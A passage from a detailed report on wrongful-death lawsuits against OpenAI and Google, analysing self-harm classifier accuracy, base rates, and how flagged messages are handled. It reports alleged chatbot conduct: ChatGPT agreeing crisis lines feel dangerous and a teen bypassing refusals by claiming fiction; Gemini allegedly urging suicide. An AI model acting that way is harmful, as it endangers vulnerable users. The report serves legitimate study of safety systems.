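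The objection is much weaker for Adam's account. His parents are suing partly on his behalf, and the records concern one person, whose conversations are already central to the case. But the Raines may also want other people's flags, because those from before May 2024 could show what OpenAI knew when it released GPT-4o. Those users have not agreed to have their records disclosed, so a judge might allow only totals or anonymous samples.

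### If OpenAI no longer has them

The copyright case also shows how easily logs can disappear. OpenAI normally removes a chat within 30 days after a user deletes it. The publishers feared that this was destroying evidence, and on May 13, 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all "output log data" that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI fought the order as an invasion of users' privacy, but Stein refused to overturn it in June. In October, Wang approved an agreement that ended the general duty to save new data, effective September 26. The publishers kept access to the data OpenAI had already saved, and OpenAI still had to preserve data from certain accounts the publishers had identified.

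The order was in force when the Raines sued in August, but it may not help them much. If Adam had deleted a chat before he died on April 11, OpenAI's usual schedule would have removed it by May 11, two days before the order. It is also unclear whether "output log data" included moderation scores, which ChatGPT does not output to the user. The order protected the data it covered from deletion but gave the Raines no right to see that data.

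A company must preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. California generally protects a company that loses electronic data before then through the routine, good-faith operation of its systems. If a company destroys evidence it had a duty to keep, a judge can fine it, treat a disputed fact as proved or, in extreme cases, decide the lawsuit against it. California jurors may also infer that evidence a party intentionally destroyed would have hurt that party's case, but federal courts allow that inference about lost electronic data only if the party meant to deprive the other side of it.

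When the duty to preserve evidence began could be decisive for the Raines. It had surely begun by August 26, when they filed. They might argue that it began months earlier because OpenAI already knew that Adam was in danger, but that argument assumes the knowledge they need the logs to prove.

If the scores are gone but the conversations survive, an expert could rerun them through the version of the classifier OpenAI used at the time. The same model should give the same text nearly the same score, so this would be much better evidence than a test with today's public tool. OpenAI would need to have kept the old model and its thresholds. Even then, the expert could say only what score the system would have given each message, not whether it reached anyone.

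## How reliable is a self-harm classifier, and what does a score mean?

Even if OpenAI's logs prove that its classifier gave a message a score of 0.9, the score may be wrong. How much weight it deserves depends partly on how OpenAI built the classifier and how rare suicidal messages are in ChatGPT conversations.

### How OpenAI trained its classifier

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the model behind OpenAI's original moderation tool. The researchers took a small GPT language model and replaced its final layer, which normally predicts the next word, with eight small networks that each score one category. One category was self-harm, defined as content that graphically describes self-harm or shows support for it. OpenAI later added separate categories for self-harm intent and instructions, so this version had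 no category specifically for a person who says they want to die.

The model learned from text that human labelers had sorted into the categories. Self-harm was hard to teach because only 0.04% of the user prompts that the researchers sampled included it. To get more examples, the researchers had GPT-3 write some, using templates that varied details such as who was speaking and when the self-harm had happened. They also used the current version of the model to find real messages to label next, picking those it scored highly and those near 0.5, where it was least certain. They then added some random messages. In one experiment, 1.85% of the messages they chose this way involved self-harm, compared with 0.09% of random messages.

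In September 2024, OpenAI replaced its text-only classifier with a model built on GPT-4o that also accepts images. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (OpenAI, 2024) describes the new model as more accurate, especially in languages other than English. The model gives separate scores for the general self-harm category, self-harm intent and self-harm instructions. Adam Raine began using ChatGPT that month, so this was the public tool during nearly all of his conversations, though OpenAI may have used a different one internally.

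### What the number measures

OpenAI says it calibrated the new model's scores to better represent the probability that content violates the relevant policy. If the calibration were perfect, about 90 of every 100 messages with a score of 0.9 would belong in the category. The score is a probability about the text rather than the user, roughly the chance that a careful labeler reading only that message would put it in the category.

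All three self-harm categories cover cutting and eating disorders as well as suicide, so a user with a high score may have been writing about an eating disorder. A message from a person in great danger may be so guarded that it scores 0.1.

A flag doesn't require a score above 0.5. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained that the tool had flagged an image for violence at 0.35. If the scores are calibrated, an image like that probably isn't violent by OpenAI's definition, and OpenAI presumably prefers flagging too many images to flagging too few. If the scores in the Raine complaint were also well calibrated, at least half of its 196 lower-scoring flags were probably false alarms under OpenAI's policy.

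OpenAI also tells developers that it plans to keep upgrading the model and that they may have to recalibrate rules that depend on particular scores. So a score of 0.9 from one version may not mean the same thing as a 0.9 from the next.

### The claim of 99.8% accuracy

The Raines allege that the Moderation API can detect self-harm content "with up to 99.8% accuracy", and they attribute the figure to "OpenAI's own documentation" without naming the document. The figure does not appear in OpenAI's announcement of the 2024 model, its current developer guide, or the information sheet it published about the model in June 2026. It is therefore unclear where the figure comes from, what OpenAI measured, or whether OpenAI measured it at all. The words "up to" suggest the best result from several tests, perhaps on one language or one kind of text.

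Accuracy, the share of all messages that a classifier gets right, including the harmless ones, is a poor measure for something this rare. If 0.05% of messages are suicidal, a program that never flags anything is 99.95% accurate, which is higher than 99.8%. When Markov and colleagues checked the work of their human labelers, they rejected accuracy as a measure because it "can be arbitrarily high" when nearly every example is harmless.

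OpenAI instead reports the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of real self-harm messages that the classifier flags. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged messages that are really about self-harm. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision, and the AUPRC summarizes this trade-off over all possible thresholds. A perfect classifier has an AUPRC of 1, while one that guesses at random has an AUPRC of about the base rate, the share of all messages that are really about self-harm.

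On a set of public text, the 2022 model had an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) of 0.807 for self-harm. For the 2024 model, OpenAI reports 0.841 for self-harm, 0.826 for self-harm intent, and only 0.673 for self-harm instructions. These figures can't be converted into an error rate at a particular threshold, but they indicate that the classifier makes a substantial number of mistakes.

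Another experiment by Markov and colleagues suggests that the mistakes depend heavily on the kind of text. When they trained a model only on public text and tested it on messages from OpenAI's customers, its AUPRC for self-harm was 0.063. Adding synthetic examples and labeled customer messages to the training data raised it to 0.621. The customer messages predate ChatGPT, and OpenAI tested the 2024 model on public data, so none of these figures measures how well a classifier works on a long, private conversation between a teenager and a chatbot.

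### Why most flags could be wrong

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. Its 0.15% estimate for weekly users covers only explicit indicators. OpenAI called both figures initial estimates that may change materially. The message figure is close to the 0.04% that Markov and colleagues found three years earlier, although they counted self-harm in general and in a different product.

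Suppose the 99.8% figure is true in the most favorable sense, so that the classifier flags 99.8% of suicidal messages (its sensitivity) and doesn't flag 99.8% of all others (its specificity). In a million messages, about 500 are suicidal, and the classifier flags 499 of them. It also flags 0.2% of the other 999,500, which is 1,999 messages. Only 499 of the 2,498 flags, or about 20%, are correct.

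The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

With these numbers, the probability that a flag is correct is (0.998 × 0.0005) ÷ [(0.998 × 0.0005) + (0.002 × 0.9995)], or about 0.20. About four in every five flags would therefore be wrong, even though the classifier is right about 998 messages in every 1,000.

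The table shows how the result changes with different assumptions. The sensitivities and specificities are hypothetical.

| Base rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (OpenAI's estimate for messages) | 99.8% | 99.8% | 20% |
| 0.05% | 90% | 99.8% | 18% |
| 0.05% | 99.8% | 99.98% | 71% |
| 0.15% (OpenAI's estimate for weekly users) | 99.8% | 99.8% | 43% |
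| 5% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 96% |

Harmless messages outnumber suicidal ones by about 2,000 to 1, so even a tiny error rate on them produces a lot of false alarms. The share of flags that are correct therefore depends much more on specificity than on sensitivity, and missing a tenth of the suicidal messages hardly changes it. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the unsafe conversations.

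The base rate can also make scores misleading. OpenAI doesn't say in its announcement what mix of messages it used to calibrate them. If it used something like the specially selected sample from 2022, in which 1.85% of messages involved self-harm, then 90% of the messages scoring 0.9 in that sample would involve self-harm. If only 0.05% of messages involved self-harm, that share would fall to about 19%, assuming the classifier still scored self-harm messages and other messages as before.

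The last row of the table is the most relevant to Adam Raine. The 20% figure applies to a message picked at random from all of ChatGPT, where most people are asking about things like recipes or code. If 5% of one user's messages are suicidal, nearly every flag on that user's account is correct. OpenAI could not use the 20% figure to dismiss flags on an account where someone had already described a suicide attempt. But the flags would become that informative only if a person or another system considered them together with the rest of the account.

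### Many flags on one account

Bayes' rule can combine several flags. It multiplies the odds that a user is at risk by how much more likely a flag is if the user is at risk than if not. At a base rate of 0.15%, the odds are about 1 to 666. With the hypothetical classifier above, a flag is 499 times as likely for a user at risk (0.998 ÷ 0.002). One flag therefore raises the odds to about 0.75 to 1, or a probability of 43%, as in the table. Multiplying by 499 again for a second flag gives 374 to 1, or 99.7%. After a third flag, the calculated probability is above 99.999%.

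This is far too optimistic, because the multiplication is valid only if the classifier's errors are independent. The classifier may repeatedly flag a novelist whose main character is suicidal, a nursing student, or someone worried about a friend, and be wrong for the same reason each time. Once it has wrongly flagged one of their messages, it is much more likely to wrongly flag the next.

Among a million hypothetical users, 1,500 are at risk and 1,000 (a made-up number) have a lasting but innocent reason to write about suicide, such as working on a novel. If everyone in both groups collects at least 20 flags and almost nobody else does, a user with 20 flags has about a 60% chance of being at risk. That is much higher than the 0.15% chance for a user picked at random, because the threshold excludes almost everyone flagged by accident. If everyone in both groups went on to collect 200 flags,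 the chance would still be about 60%, because the extra flags wouldn't distinguish the novelists from the people at risk, though reading three or four of the messages probably would.

It may be hard to tell whether a flagged message is fiction. The Raines quote an exchange in which ChatGPT resisted a request and offered crisis resources, and their son then told it that he was building a character. Fiction often causes false alarms, but it is also an easy excuse for someone who wants the chatbot to keep answering.

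The number of flags also depends on how much a person writes. If Adam wrote half of the alleged 650 messages a day, a classifier that wrongly flagged 0.2% of harmless messages would produce four or five false flags a week even if none of his messages concerned self-harm. The alleged April rate of over 20 flags a week is well above that. The alleged December rate of two or three a week might be no higher than false flags alone would produce, depending on how much he was writing then. A rising share of flagged messages would be better evidence of a worsening crisis than a rising count, because heavier use alone can raise the count.

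Reviewing a whole account can also reveal risk that no single message's score would show. OpenAI says signals can be spread across messages or hidden in otherwise ordinary conversations. A user might mention giving away a guitar, then ask how to close a bank account, then thank the chatbot for everything, without any one message scoring above 0.1.

### What the classifier misses

The most striking alleged miss is the score of zero for Adam's last photograph. All three self-harm categories in the Moderation API accept images, so this can't be the zero that the API automatically returns when a developer sends only an image and the category accepts only text.

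The category definitions may be a better explanation. The general category covers acts of self-harm, and a photograph of an object doesn't show an act. The intent category requires a speaker who expresses something, and a photograph alone has no speaker. The classifier could have applied these definitions reasonably and still produced a score that was useless for protecting him.

The classifier's input also matters. The 2024 model can score an image alone or with text, and the Raines don't say which happened here. Anyone who knew what Adam had been writing would have understood the photograph immediately. If the classifier scored the photograph alone, it lacked that context and might have given a much higher score with his messages included.

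A classifier can also miss text it should flag. Markov and colleagues found that their model handled typos and deliberate misspellings poorly, and only about 5% of its training samples were in languages other than English. OpenAI says the 2024 model did 42% better than its predecessor on a test of 40 languages, so the predecessor probably missed a great deal in some of them.

Indirect statements may be the hardest to catch. Hanson's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, written for the Future of Privacy Forum, describes pilot studies in which chatbots responded well to explicit statements of intent but inconsistently to vague or passive ones. In one test, a user mentioned wondering about death lately, though not about how or when it would happen. The chatbot treated this as a philosophical question and gave no crisis resources. This failure involved a chatbot rather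 than a moderation classifier, but a classifier that scores one message at a time has even less context.

A classifier's misses are harder to study than its false alarms because a miss leaves no flag for a reviewer to check. A company can find misses only by reading conversations that the classifier passed as harmless. The absence of flags on an account is therefore weak evidence that its user was safe.

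### Can the scores distinguish mild risk from severe risk?

Krishnan and colleagues tested this with 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people in crisis. A psychiatrist sorted the posts into four levels. "Indicator" posts mention suicide without any clear personal risk, and "ideation" posts express passive thoughts such as wishing not to exist. "Behavior" posts combine active suicidal thoughts with signs such as access to means, and "attempt" posts describe a past or imminent attempt. The researchers converted the Moderation API's scores into the same four levels, using cutoffs of 0.10, 0.35 and 0.70 in one version and a weighted mix of the three self-harm scores in another.

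The scores separated the two lower levels from the two higher ones well. The better version had an F1 of 0.860, compared with 0.565 for random guessing. F1 combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1. But a very simple model based only on which words appeared in a post, trained on other posts from the same set, got 0.858, so making this distinction on a crisis forum may not take much understanding.

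The API did much worse at telling all four levels apart. Its average F1 across the levels was 0.395, compared with 0.562 for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small general-purpose language model given a clinician's written definitions of each level. The API mostly erred by rating posts as too severe. The weighted version put 69 of the 123 "behavior" posts and 21 of the 54 "ideation" posts into the "attempt" level. The researchers' cutoffs would also put the invented message about not wanting to be here any more into "attempt", although it sounds like passive ideation.

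The highest scores in the Raine complaint are hard to interpret. A score above 0.9 may mean the classifier is very sure the text concerns self-harm, without meaning that the danger is greater than at 0.6.

The researchers also tested the API on 405 single sentences written by a clinician, 180 of which didn't mention suicide. This set was closer to ordinary traffic. The API's F1 for separating low from high risk fell to between 0.40 and 0.43 because it rated many lower-risk sentences too high. The drop may be partly due to the cutoffs, which the researchers had set by hand after looking at the Reddit scores.

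Claude had an advantage in this comparison because it received definitions written by the psychiatrist whose labels it was supposed to match. The API had no such definitions, and OpenAI designed it for a different task. The study also can't show how often a flag is correct on ChatGPT, because all 516 posts came from a crisis forum. It does suggest that a better measure of severity was feasible by 2026, at about a dollar per thousand posts for Claude.

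Krishnan and colleagues also summarize a 2026 study by Kalinich and colleagues, who tested 127 openly available language models on simpler tasks, such as detecting whether a text showed suicidal thoughts at all. Newer and larger models generally did better. Versions with special training in mental health or safety did not reliably do better than the models they were based on.

Even the psychiatrists did not always agree. When three of them independently rated 20 of the Reddit posts, each pair gave different levels to two or three posts, though never by more than one level. A claim of 99.8% accuracy is hard to take at face value when the experts who would have to supply the right answers differ on more than a tenth of the cases. (They would probably agree more often on a simple yes or no.)

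### Tests of chatbots' replies

Other recent studies test how chatbots respond to suicidal users, which takes more than detection, though these studies are sometimes cited as evidence about detection. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), who all work at the mental health company Spring Health, examined the company's automated test, VERA-MH. They simulated 90 conversations in which one language model played a user and another (GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro) responded as the chatbot. Three clinicians and a language model judge rated each conversation for safety.

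The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the judge's agreement with their majority view was 0.81. That is high enough to make the automated test useful, but four judge models caught only 77% to 85% of the behavior that the clinicians considered potentially very harmful. The most common disagreement between two clinicians was that one rated the chatbot's behavior as best practice and the other rated it as potentially very harmful.

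In half of the conversations, the main judge gave the chatbot the worst rating for failing to find out whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. Detecting possible risk was not among the areas where the judge gave that rating. The chatbots seem to have usually detected possible risk but often didn't ask the question that would have shown how serious it was, which bears directly on what flags can show. However, the clinicians rated the simulated users' way of communicating as only somewhat realistic, and these users often disclosed more or less about their thoughts than the researchers had intended.

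OpenAI's October 2025 figures also concern the chatbot's replies. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated GPT-5 followed the company's guidelines 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI graded these replies automatically. When clinicians judged replies to sensitive conversations, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. None of these figures is an error rate for the moderation classifier, and a chatbot's replies could improve without any change in how accurately OpenAI flags messages.

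### Detecting suicidal talk and predicting suicide

All of these studies compare a machine's output with an expert's opinion of some text, and none follows people to find out what happened to them. Krishnan and colleagues state that their labels are judgments about single posts, made without an interview or a medical history, and do not measure suicide risk.

A flag can be correct about a message and still be a poor predictor of what the user will do. Most people who say they want to die do not go on to kill themselves, and some people who kill themselves never tell a chatbot that they want to die. Risk can also change within hours, for instance after a bereavement or heavy drinking.

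Clinicians, who can assess patients in person, have tried to predict suicide with questionnaires and risk scales. Krishnan and colleagues cite reviews by Chan and colleagues (2016) and Fazel and Runeson (2020) as evidence that these tools balance sensitivity and specificity poorly and produce false alarms that add to clinicians' workload. Hanson knows of no highly accurate and widely validated method for predicting suicide at scale outside clinical settings.

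The base rate is again a large part of the problem. Suppose that one in 1,000 people in some high-risk group will die by suicide within a year, and that a test correctly identifies 80% of those who will and 80% of those who won't. (These figures are made up too.) The test would be positive for about 201 of every 1,000 people, and only about one in 250 of those positive results would be followed by a suicide within the year.

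OpenAI can fairly argue from this that it could not have used any score to predict that Adam Raine would die on April 11. But doctors act on signs of suicide risk without a reliable prediction. In the scheme that Krishnan and colleagues use, even passive thoughts of suicide call for a direct conversation and a safety plan, and access to means calls for a prompt evaluation. A flag that is right one time in five is poor grounds for sending police to someone's home, but it may be more than enough reason to ask the user whether they are safe.

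## What happens inside a company after a message is flagged?

Between asking a user whether they are safe and sending police to their home, a company can do many other things with a flag.

### The possible routes

A company can simply store the flag. Analysts may later include the flag in statistics, or engineers may use the message to retrain the classifier, but neither use helps the person who wrote the message.

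Software can also act on the flag immediately, without any employee knowing. It can hold back a reply the chatbot has drafted, display a helpline number, hand the conversation to a different model, or save a note that makes the chatbot more careful in later conversations. If the flag is wrong, someone may see a helpline number they don't need, such as a novelist writing about self-harm.

In the other routes, a person reads the conversation and might dismiss the flag, ban the account, alert a parent or friend, or call the police. Reviewers can often tell a novelist from someone in danger, but there are far more flags than a small team could read. OpenAI's October 2025 estimate implies that more than 1.2 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If reading one conversation from each of them took ten minutes (a guess), OpenAI would need 200,000 hours of review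 a week, or 5,000 full-time reviewers. With the hypothetical classifier that was right about 43% of the users it flagged, false alarms would raise that to more than 11,000 reviewers.

A company could have people review every self-harm flag, since large social media companies have employed as many moderators as that would take. But OpenAI describes its review teams as small, so it can send them only a fraction of its flags. The simplest way to limit the number is to set a much higher threshold for human review than for showing a helpline message.

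### OpenAI's practice in August 2025

OpenAI described its practice on August 26, 2025, the day the Raines sued. For self-harm, every step it described was automatic. It had trained ChatGPT to refer people who expressed suicidal intent to a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in the United Kingdom. Classifiers also checked the chatbot's replies and blocked those that went against its safety training, with stronger protections for minors and for people who weren't logged in. During very long sessions, ChatGPT suggested taking a break.

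OpenAI handled threats to other people separately. If it detected a user planning to harm someone else, it sent the conversation to a small team trained on its usage policies, who could ban the account. If the team found an imminent threat of serious physical harm, OpenAI might tell the police. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing the "uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions".

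Some suicidal people fear a visit from the police. Alice Carrier, whose mother later sued OpenAI, told ChatGPT that crisis lines only call the police or hang up. If users expected ChatGPT to do the same, they might stop telling it about their suicidal thoughts. This is a reason not to call the police, but a reviewer could have read a self-harm conversation and improved the chatbot's next reply without telling anyone outside OpenAI. The company did not explain why it had no such step.

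Without that step, the automatic safeguards had to work alone, and the two weaknesses OpenAI acknowledged could affect the same conversation. After many messages, ChatGPT might give an answer that broke its rules, and the classifier meant to block it might underrate its severity. OpenAI said it was tuning the thresholds, which would block more of the underrated answers but also more harmless ones.

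### What OpenAI added later

A week after that post, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced a plan to route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Under this plan, a flag could change which model answered the user, but it still wouldn't reach a person.

OpenAI began notifying some parents about flagged conversations on September 29, 2025, according to its *Introducing parental controls* (2025). A parent and a teenager first link their accounts. If OpenAI's systems then detect that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small team of "specially trained people" reviews the situation. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone alert, unless the parent has opted out. According to The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT's new parental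 controls* (2025), the parent learns that there may be a risk but gets no details of the conversation, and OpenAI did not specify who the reviewers were. Their training matters because a clinician and a content moderator might judge the same conversation differently.

OpenAI said it expected some false alarms and would rather alert a parent than stay silent. It was also working out when to contact the police or other emergency services, for instance if there was an imminent threat to a teenager's life and it couldn't reach a parent. Five weeks earlier, it had said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police.

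A teenager must agree to link accounts with a parent and can later undo the link, although OpenAI then tells the parent. The alerts therefore don't protect a teenager who hides their use of ChatGPT from their parents. The Raines learned what their son had been telling ChatGPT by searching his devices after he died, so the alerts might not have reached them even if OpenAI had introduced the feature a year earlier.

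OpenAI followed in May 2026 with Trusted Contact, which lets adults choose a friend or relative for the company to alert. OpenAI says the chosen person has a week to accept the invitation, and either person can later end the arrangement. Before a reviewer decides whether the concern is serious, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify their contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. A flag can therefore do some good even if reviewers dismiss it. The feature is least useful to people too isolated to have anyone to name.

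That month, OpenAI also described its "safety summaries", short notes about earlier conversations that help ChatGPT recognize risk later. In OpenAI's own tests, the wider update improved safe responses to suicide and self-harm by 50% in long single conversations and by 39% across several conversations. OpenAI didn't give the starting rates, so it is hard to tell how often ChatGPT still fails. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Some presumably contain mistakes, which could matter if a lawyer later uses one as a record of what a user said.

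| What OpenAI does | When | Who it covers | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT suggests a crisis line | Training since early 2023 | All users | None described |
| A classifier blocks an unsafe reply | In use by August 2025 | All users, with stronger protections for minors and logged-out users | None described |
| A reasoning model takes over | Announced September 2025 | Users in sensitive conversations | None described |
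| OpenAI alerts a parent | Since September 2025 | Teenagers with linked accounts | Before the alert |
| OpenAI alerts a trusted contact | Since May 2026 | Adults who enroll | Before the alert |
| A safety summary informs later replies | Described in May 2026 | Users in rare, high-risk situations | None described |
| OpenAI notifies the police | In use by August 2025 | Users who pose an imminent threat to others | Before the report |

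It is less clear what happens to a suicidal adult who has not named a contact. OpenAI said in April 2026 that trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations to decide whether the user has broken its policies or might commit violence, whether the case needs a closer look, or whether they can dismiss it. Telling a chatbot that you want to die is not obviously a policy violation or a sign of violence, so these adults may still get only the automatic steps.

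### Other companies' safeguards

Anthropic said in December 2025 that it runs a classifier on conversations with its chatbot Claude to detect possible suicidal thoughts. If the classifier flags a conversation, a banner appears with links to helplines and other human support. The classifier can also flag fictional stories about suicide. This matters little for a banner but would be a serious defect in a system that called the police.

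By October 2024, Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, had a similar pop-up triggered by certain phrases about self-harm. A year later, it announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The ban removes a large source of risk without requiring the company to work out which teenager is in danger, but the company still has to identify who is under 18, and the ban does nothing for adults.

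Google says the safeguards in its Gemini chatbot guide users to professional help when they express distress or raise the prospect of self-harm. In *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit*, the company doesn't mention any alert to a friend or review by an employee.

### Gavalas v. Google

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, began using Gemini in August 2025 and died by suicide on October 2. His father, Joel, sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, in federal court in California on March 4, 2026. He alleges that Gemini spoke to his son as a romantic partner, drew him into an imaginary war and sent him on an armed mission near Miami's airport. He also alleges that Gemini then presented suicide as a way for the two to be together.

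The lawsuit also alleges that Google's moderation system put 38 "sensitive query" flags on his account, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Google Gemini Chatbot Urged Florida Man to End His Life*. Google allegedly did not restrict the account or have a human review the conversations. The Miami Herald reports that the flags came within five weeks and that the account allegedly stayed open even after he uploaded a video of himself crying and professing his love for the chatbot.

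Another allegation seems to contradict this. In a passage quoted by CBS News, the father's lawyers write that "no self-harm detection was triggered", that Google's controls for escalating a conversation stayed off, and that nobody stepped in. The 38 markers could cover self-harm, violence or illegal activity, so they may all have been about violence or crime, in which case the classifier may have missed the danger of suicide altogether. Or the lawyers may mean that no protective step followed, even if a classifier recognized self-harm. In that case, Google's system detected the danger but wasn't connected to anything that would stop the conversation.

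The name "sensitive query" sounds more like a label from Google's own system than one an analyst would invent. If it is, these markers may be better evidence of what the company recorded at the time than the scores in the Raine complaint, which someone may have calculated later. But the markers are less specific than the scores, so an employee who saw only that an account had 38 sensitive queries wouldn't know whether its owner was suicidal, violent or asking about drugs.

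The allegation about human review is also uncertain. Jay Edelson, the lawyer for both Joel Gavalas and the Raines, said it was not clear whether the most alarming conversations had ever reached Google's human reviewers, according to Fortune (2026). The family can tell that nobody from Google intervened, but an employee could have opened a conversation and done nothing. Google's access records would be better evidence of whether that happened than anything on Jonathan Gavalas's devices.

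Google replied that Gemini had told him it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline "many times". It also said that its models generally perform well in such conversations but are not perfect. A company representative described the exchanges to the Miami Herald as fantasy role-play. That description fits awkwardly with the referrals, because referring someone to a hotline means treating the danger as possibly real. Google could fairly defend the referrals as a simple precaution when a chatbot can't tell fantasy from crisis, but that uncertainty would also be a good reason to have a person look at the conversation.

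Fortune (2026) reports that Google also cited an evaluation in which Gemini 3 was the only model to pass every critical test of how AI handles self-harm. Gavalas used an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the result is weak evidence about his conversations.

His father wants the court to require Gemini to shut down automatically when self-harm content triggers a flag, and to send crisis-level content to human reviewers. The first demand would end many harmless conversations unless the classifier were much more precise than a general "sensitive query" marker. The second would let reviewers correct some of the classifier's mistakes, but it would also require employees to read a lot of private conversations.

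In May 2026, Google asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that a chatbot's changing outputs are not a suitable basis for product liability claims (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). In July, it added that the alleged danger lay in words and ideas, and relied on the First Amendment (MLex, *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case*, 2026). Neither argument depends on whether anyone at Google saw the markers.

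### Carrier v. OpenAI

Alice Carrier was a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal who died by suicide on July 2, 2025. Her mother, Kristie Carrier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 11, 2026. In Tech Justice Law's *Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), she alleges that Alice expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times between January 2024 and July 2025. She also alleges that OpenAI's systems never ended a conversation or flagged a message for human review.

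OpenAI may still have had a record of the risk. Carrier also alleges that OpenAI's moderation technology analyzes every message in real time, scores it in several risk categories and compares the scores with set thresholds. If so, Alice's messages received scores, and some may have crossed a threshold without going to a reviewer. Reuters' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) reports that the systems allegedly never flagged the conversations "for human review", which is different from alleging that OpenAI "never flagged" her at all.

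Carrier may not yet be able to prove even the narrower claim. The transcripts show that ChatGPT kept replying, but not whether anyone at OpenAI read them. Her allegation is plausible mainly because it fits OpenAI's description of its practice. She cites the company's August 2025 post as evidence that it could escalate worrying conversations to people "trained to provide support" and to the police. In that post, however, OpenAI described human review only for threats to others, by a team trained on its usage policies. If that description was also accurate in July, Alice's messages did not reach a reviewer because OpenAI had not built a route for them. That would support a claim that the system was badly designed more than one that it malfunctioned.

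ChatGPT responded to some of the signs. Carrier acknowledges that it encouraged Alice to call a crisis line and make a safety plan in March 2024, and gave her a crisis number the night before she died. But when Alice rejected crisis lines, ChatGPT allegedly agreed that calling one could "feel downright dangerous" and said it wouldn't push the suggestion. It also allegedly ended its replies by inviting her to keep talking. OpenAI generally explains such failures by saying that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

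In one of the last conversations, Alice told ChatGPT she wanted to attempt suicide again. The software automatically summarized the conversation in a title, "Trying Again Together", and saved it to help Alice find the chat later, not to warn anybody.

Counting messages might not have given anyone a timely warning either. Forty-one messages over 18 months is about two a month, far fewer than the flags the Raines allege. Carrier describes waves of suicidal messages in early 2024, April 2025 and the summer of 2025, and several explicit ones in the last two days that a reviewer would have needed to see quickly.

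The alerts OpenAI added later might not have helped Alice. She was too old for the parental alerts, and Trusted Contact would have worked only if she had enrolled. In Tech Justice Law's *Mother of ChatGPT Victim Sues OpenAI*, her mother's lawyers say they want the court to order safeguards that apply by default.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died by suicide. The previous June, while looking for abuse of its service, OpenAI had identified her ChatGPT account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to Fortune. The company banned the account and considered telling the police, but did not. Van Rootselaar got around the ban with a second account.

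The Executive Brief's *OpenAI faces wrongful death suit after ChatGPT allegedly discouraged hotline contact* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI staff debated whether to step in after the company's systems flagged the conversations, and that OpenAI's leaders decided against it. After the shooting, OpenAI said the activity had not met its threshold for a police report, which was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others.

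The main facts here are firmer than in the two lawsuits, because OpenAI acknowledged that it had identified the account and considered reporting it. They also show that the right response can remain unclear after human review. The reviewers had to predict violence months in advance from what one user had typed. A threshold that requires imminent danger will exclude many people who become dangerous later, but with a lower threshold the police would receive more reports about people who were only fantasizing.

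In April 2026, OpenAI said its criteria for telling the police were flexible, because a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. It also said that banning someone may include closing their other accounts and trying to stop them from opening new ones. The Tumbler Ridge shooting may well have influenced this wording, though OpenAI did not mention it. Banning a suicidal user would make little sense, since it would cut off the conversation without getting the person any help.

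OpenAI's staff discussed Van Rootselaar's account partly because the company had a process for sending threats of violence to human reviewers. OpenAI says it had no such process for self-harm when Alice Carrier died the following month. Any scores her messages received may only have been stored in a database, and the same may be true of the 38 markers on Jonathan Gavalas's account. A headline saying that a company "flagged" a user could therefore refer to entries that nobody opened, as may be the case for Gavalas, or to a flag that led employees to discuss whether to call the police, as happened with Van Rootselaar.

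## Does an automated flag give the company actual knowledge?

If no employee opened the 38 markers on Jonathan Gavalas's account, Google can argue that nobody there was aware of them. His father can answer that Google built the system that created them. Judges developed the rules on corporate knowledge when nearly all of a company's information passed through people, so the rules don't clearly favor either side.

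### The ordinary rule

The law generally treats a company as knowing what its agents learn in the course of their work. Section 5.03 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the law that American courts often follow, imputes notice of a fact to the principal, the person or company the agent works for, if the agent "knows or has reason to know" the fact and it is material to the agent's duties.

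The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a case in which homeowners hired roofers, who ordered shingles and opened the packages. The manufacturer had printed its purchase terms on the wrapping, including a clause that sent disputes to arbitration. A federal appeals court decided that the homeowners could not claim they were unaware of the terms, because the roofers' notice counted as the homeowners' own.

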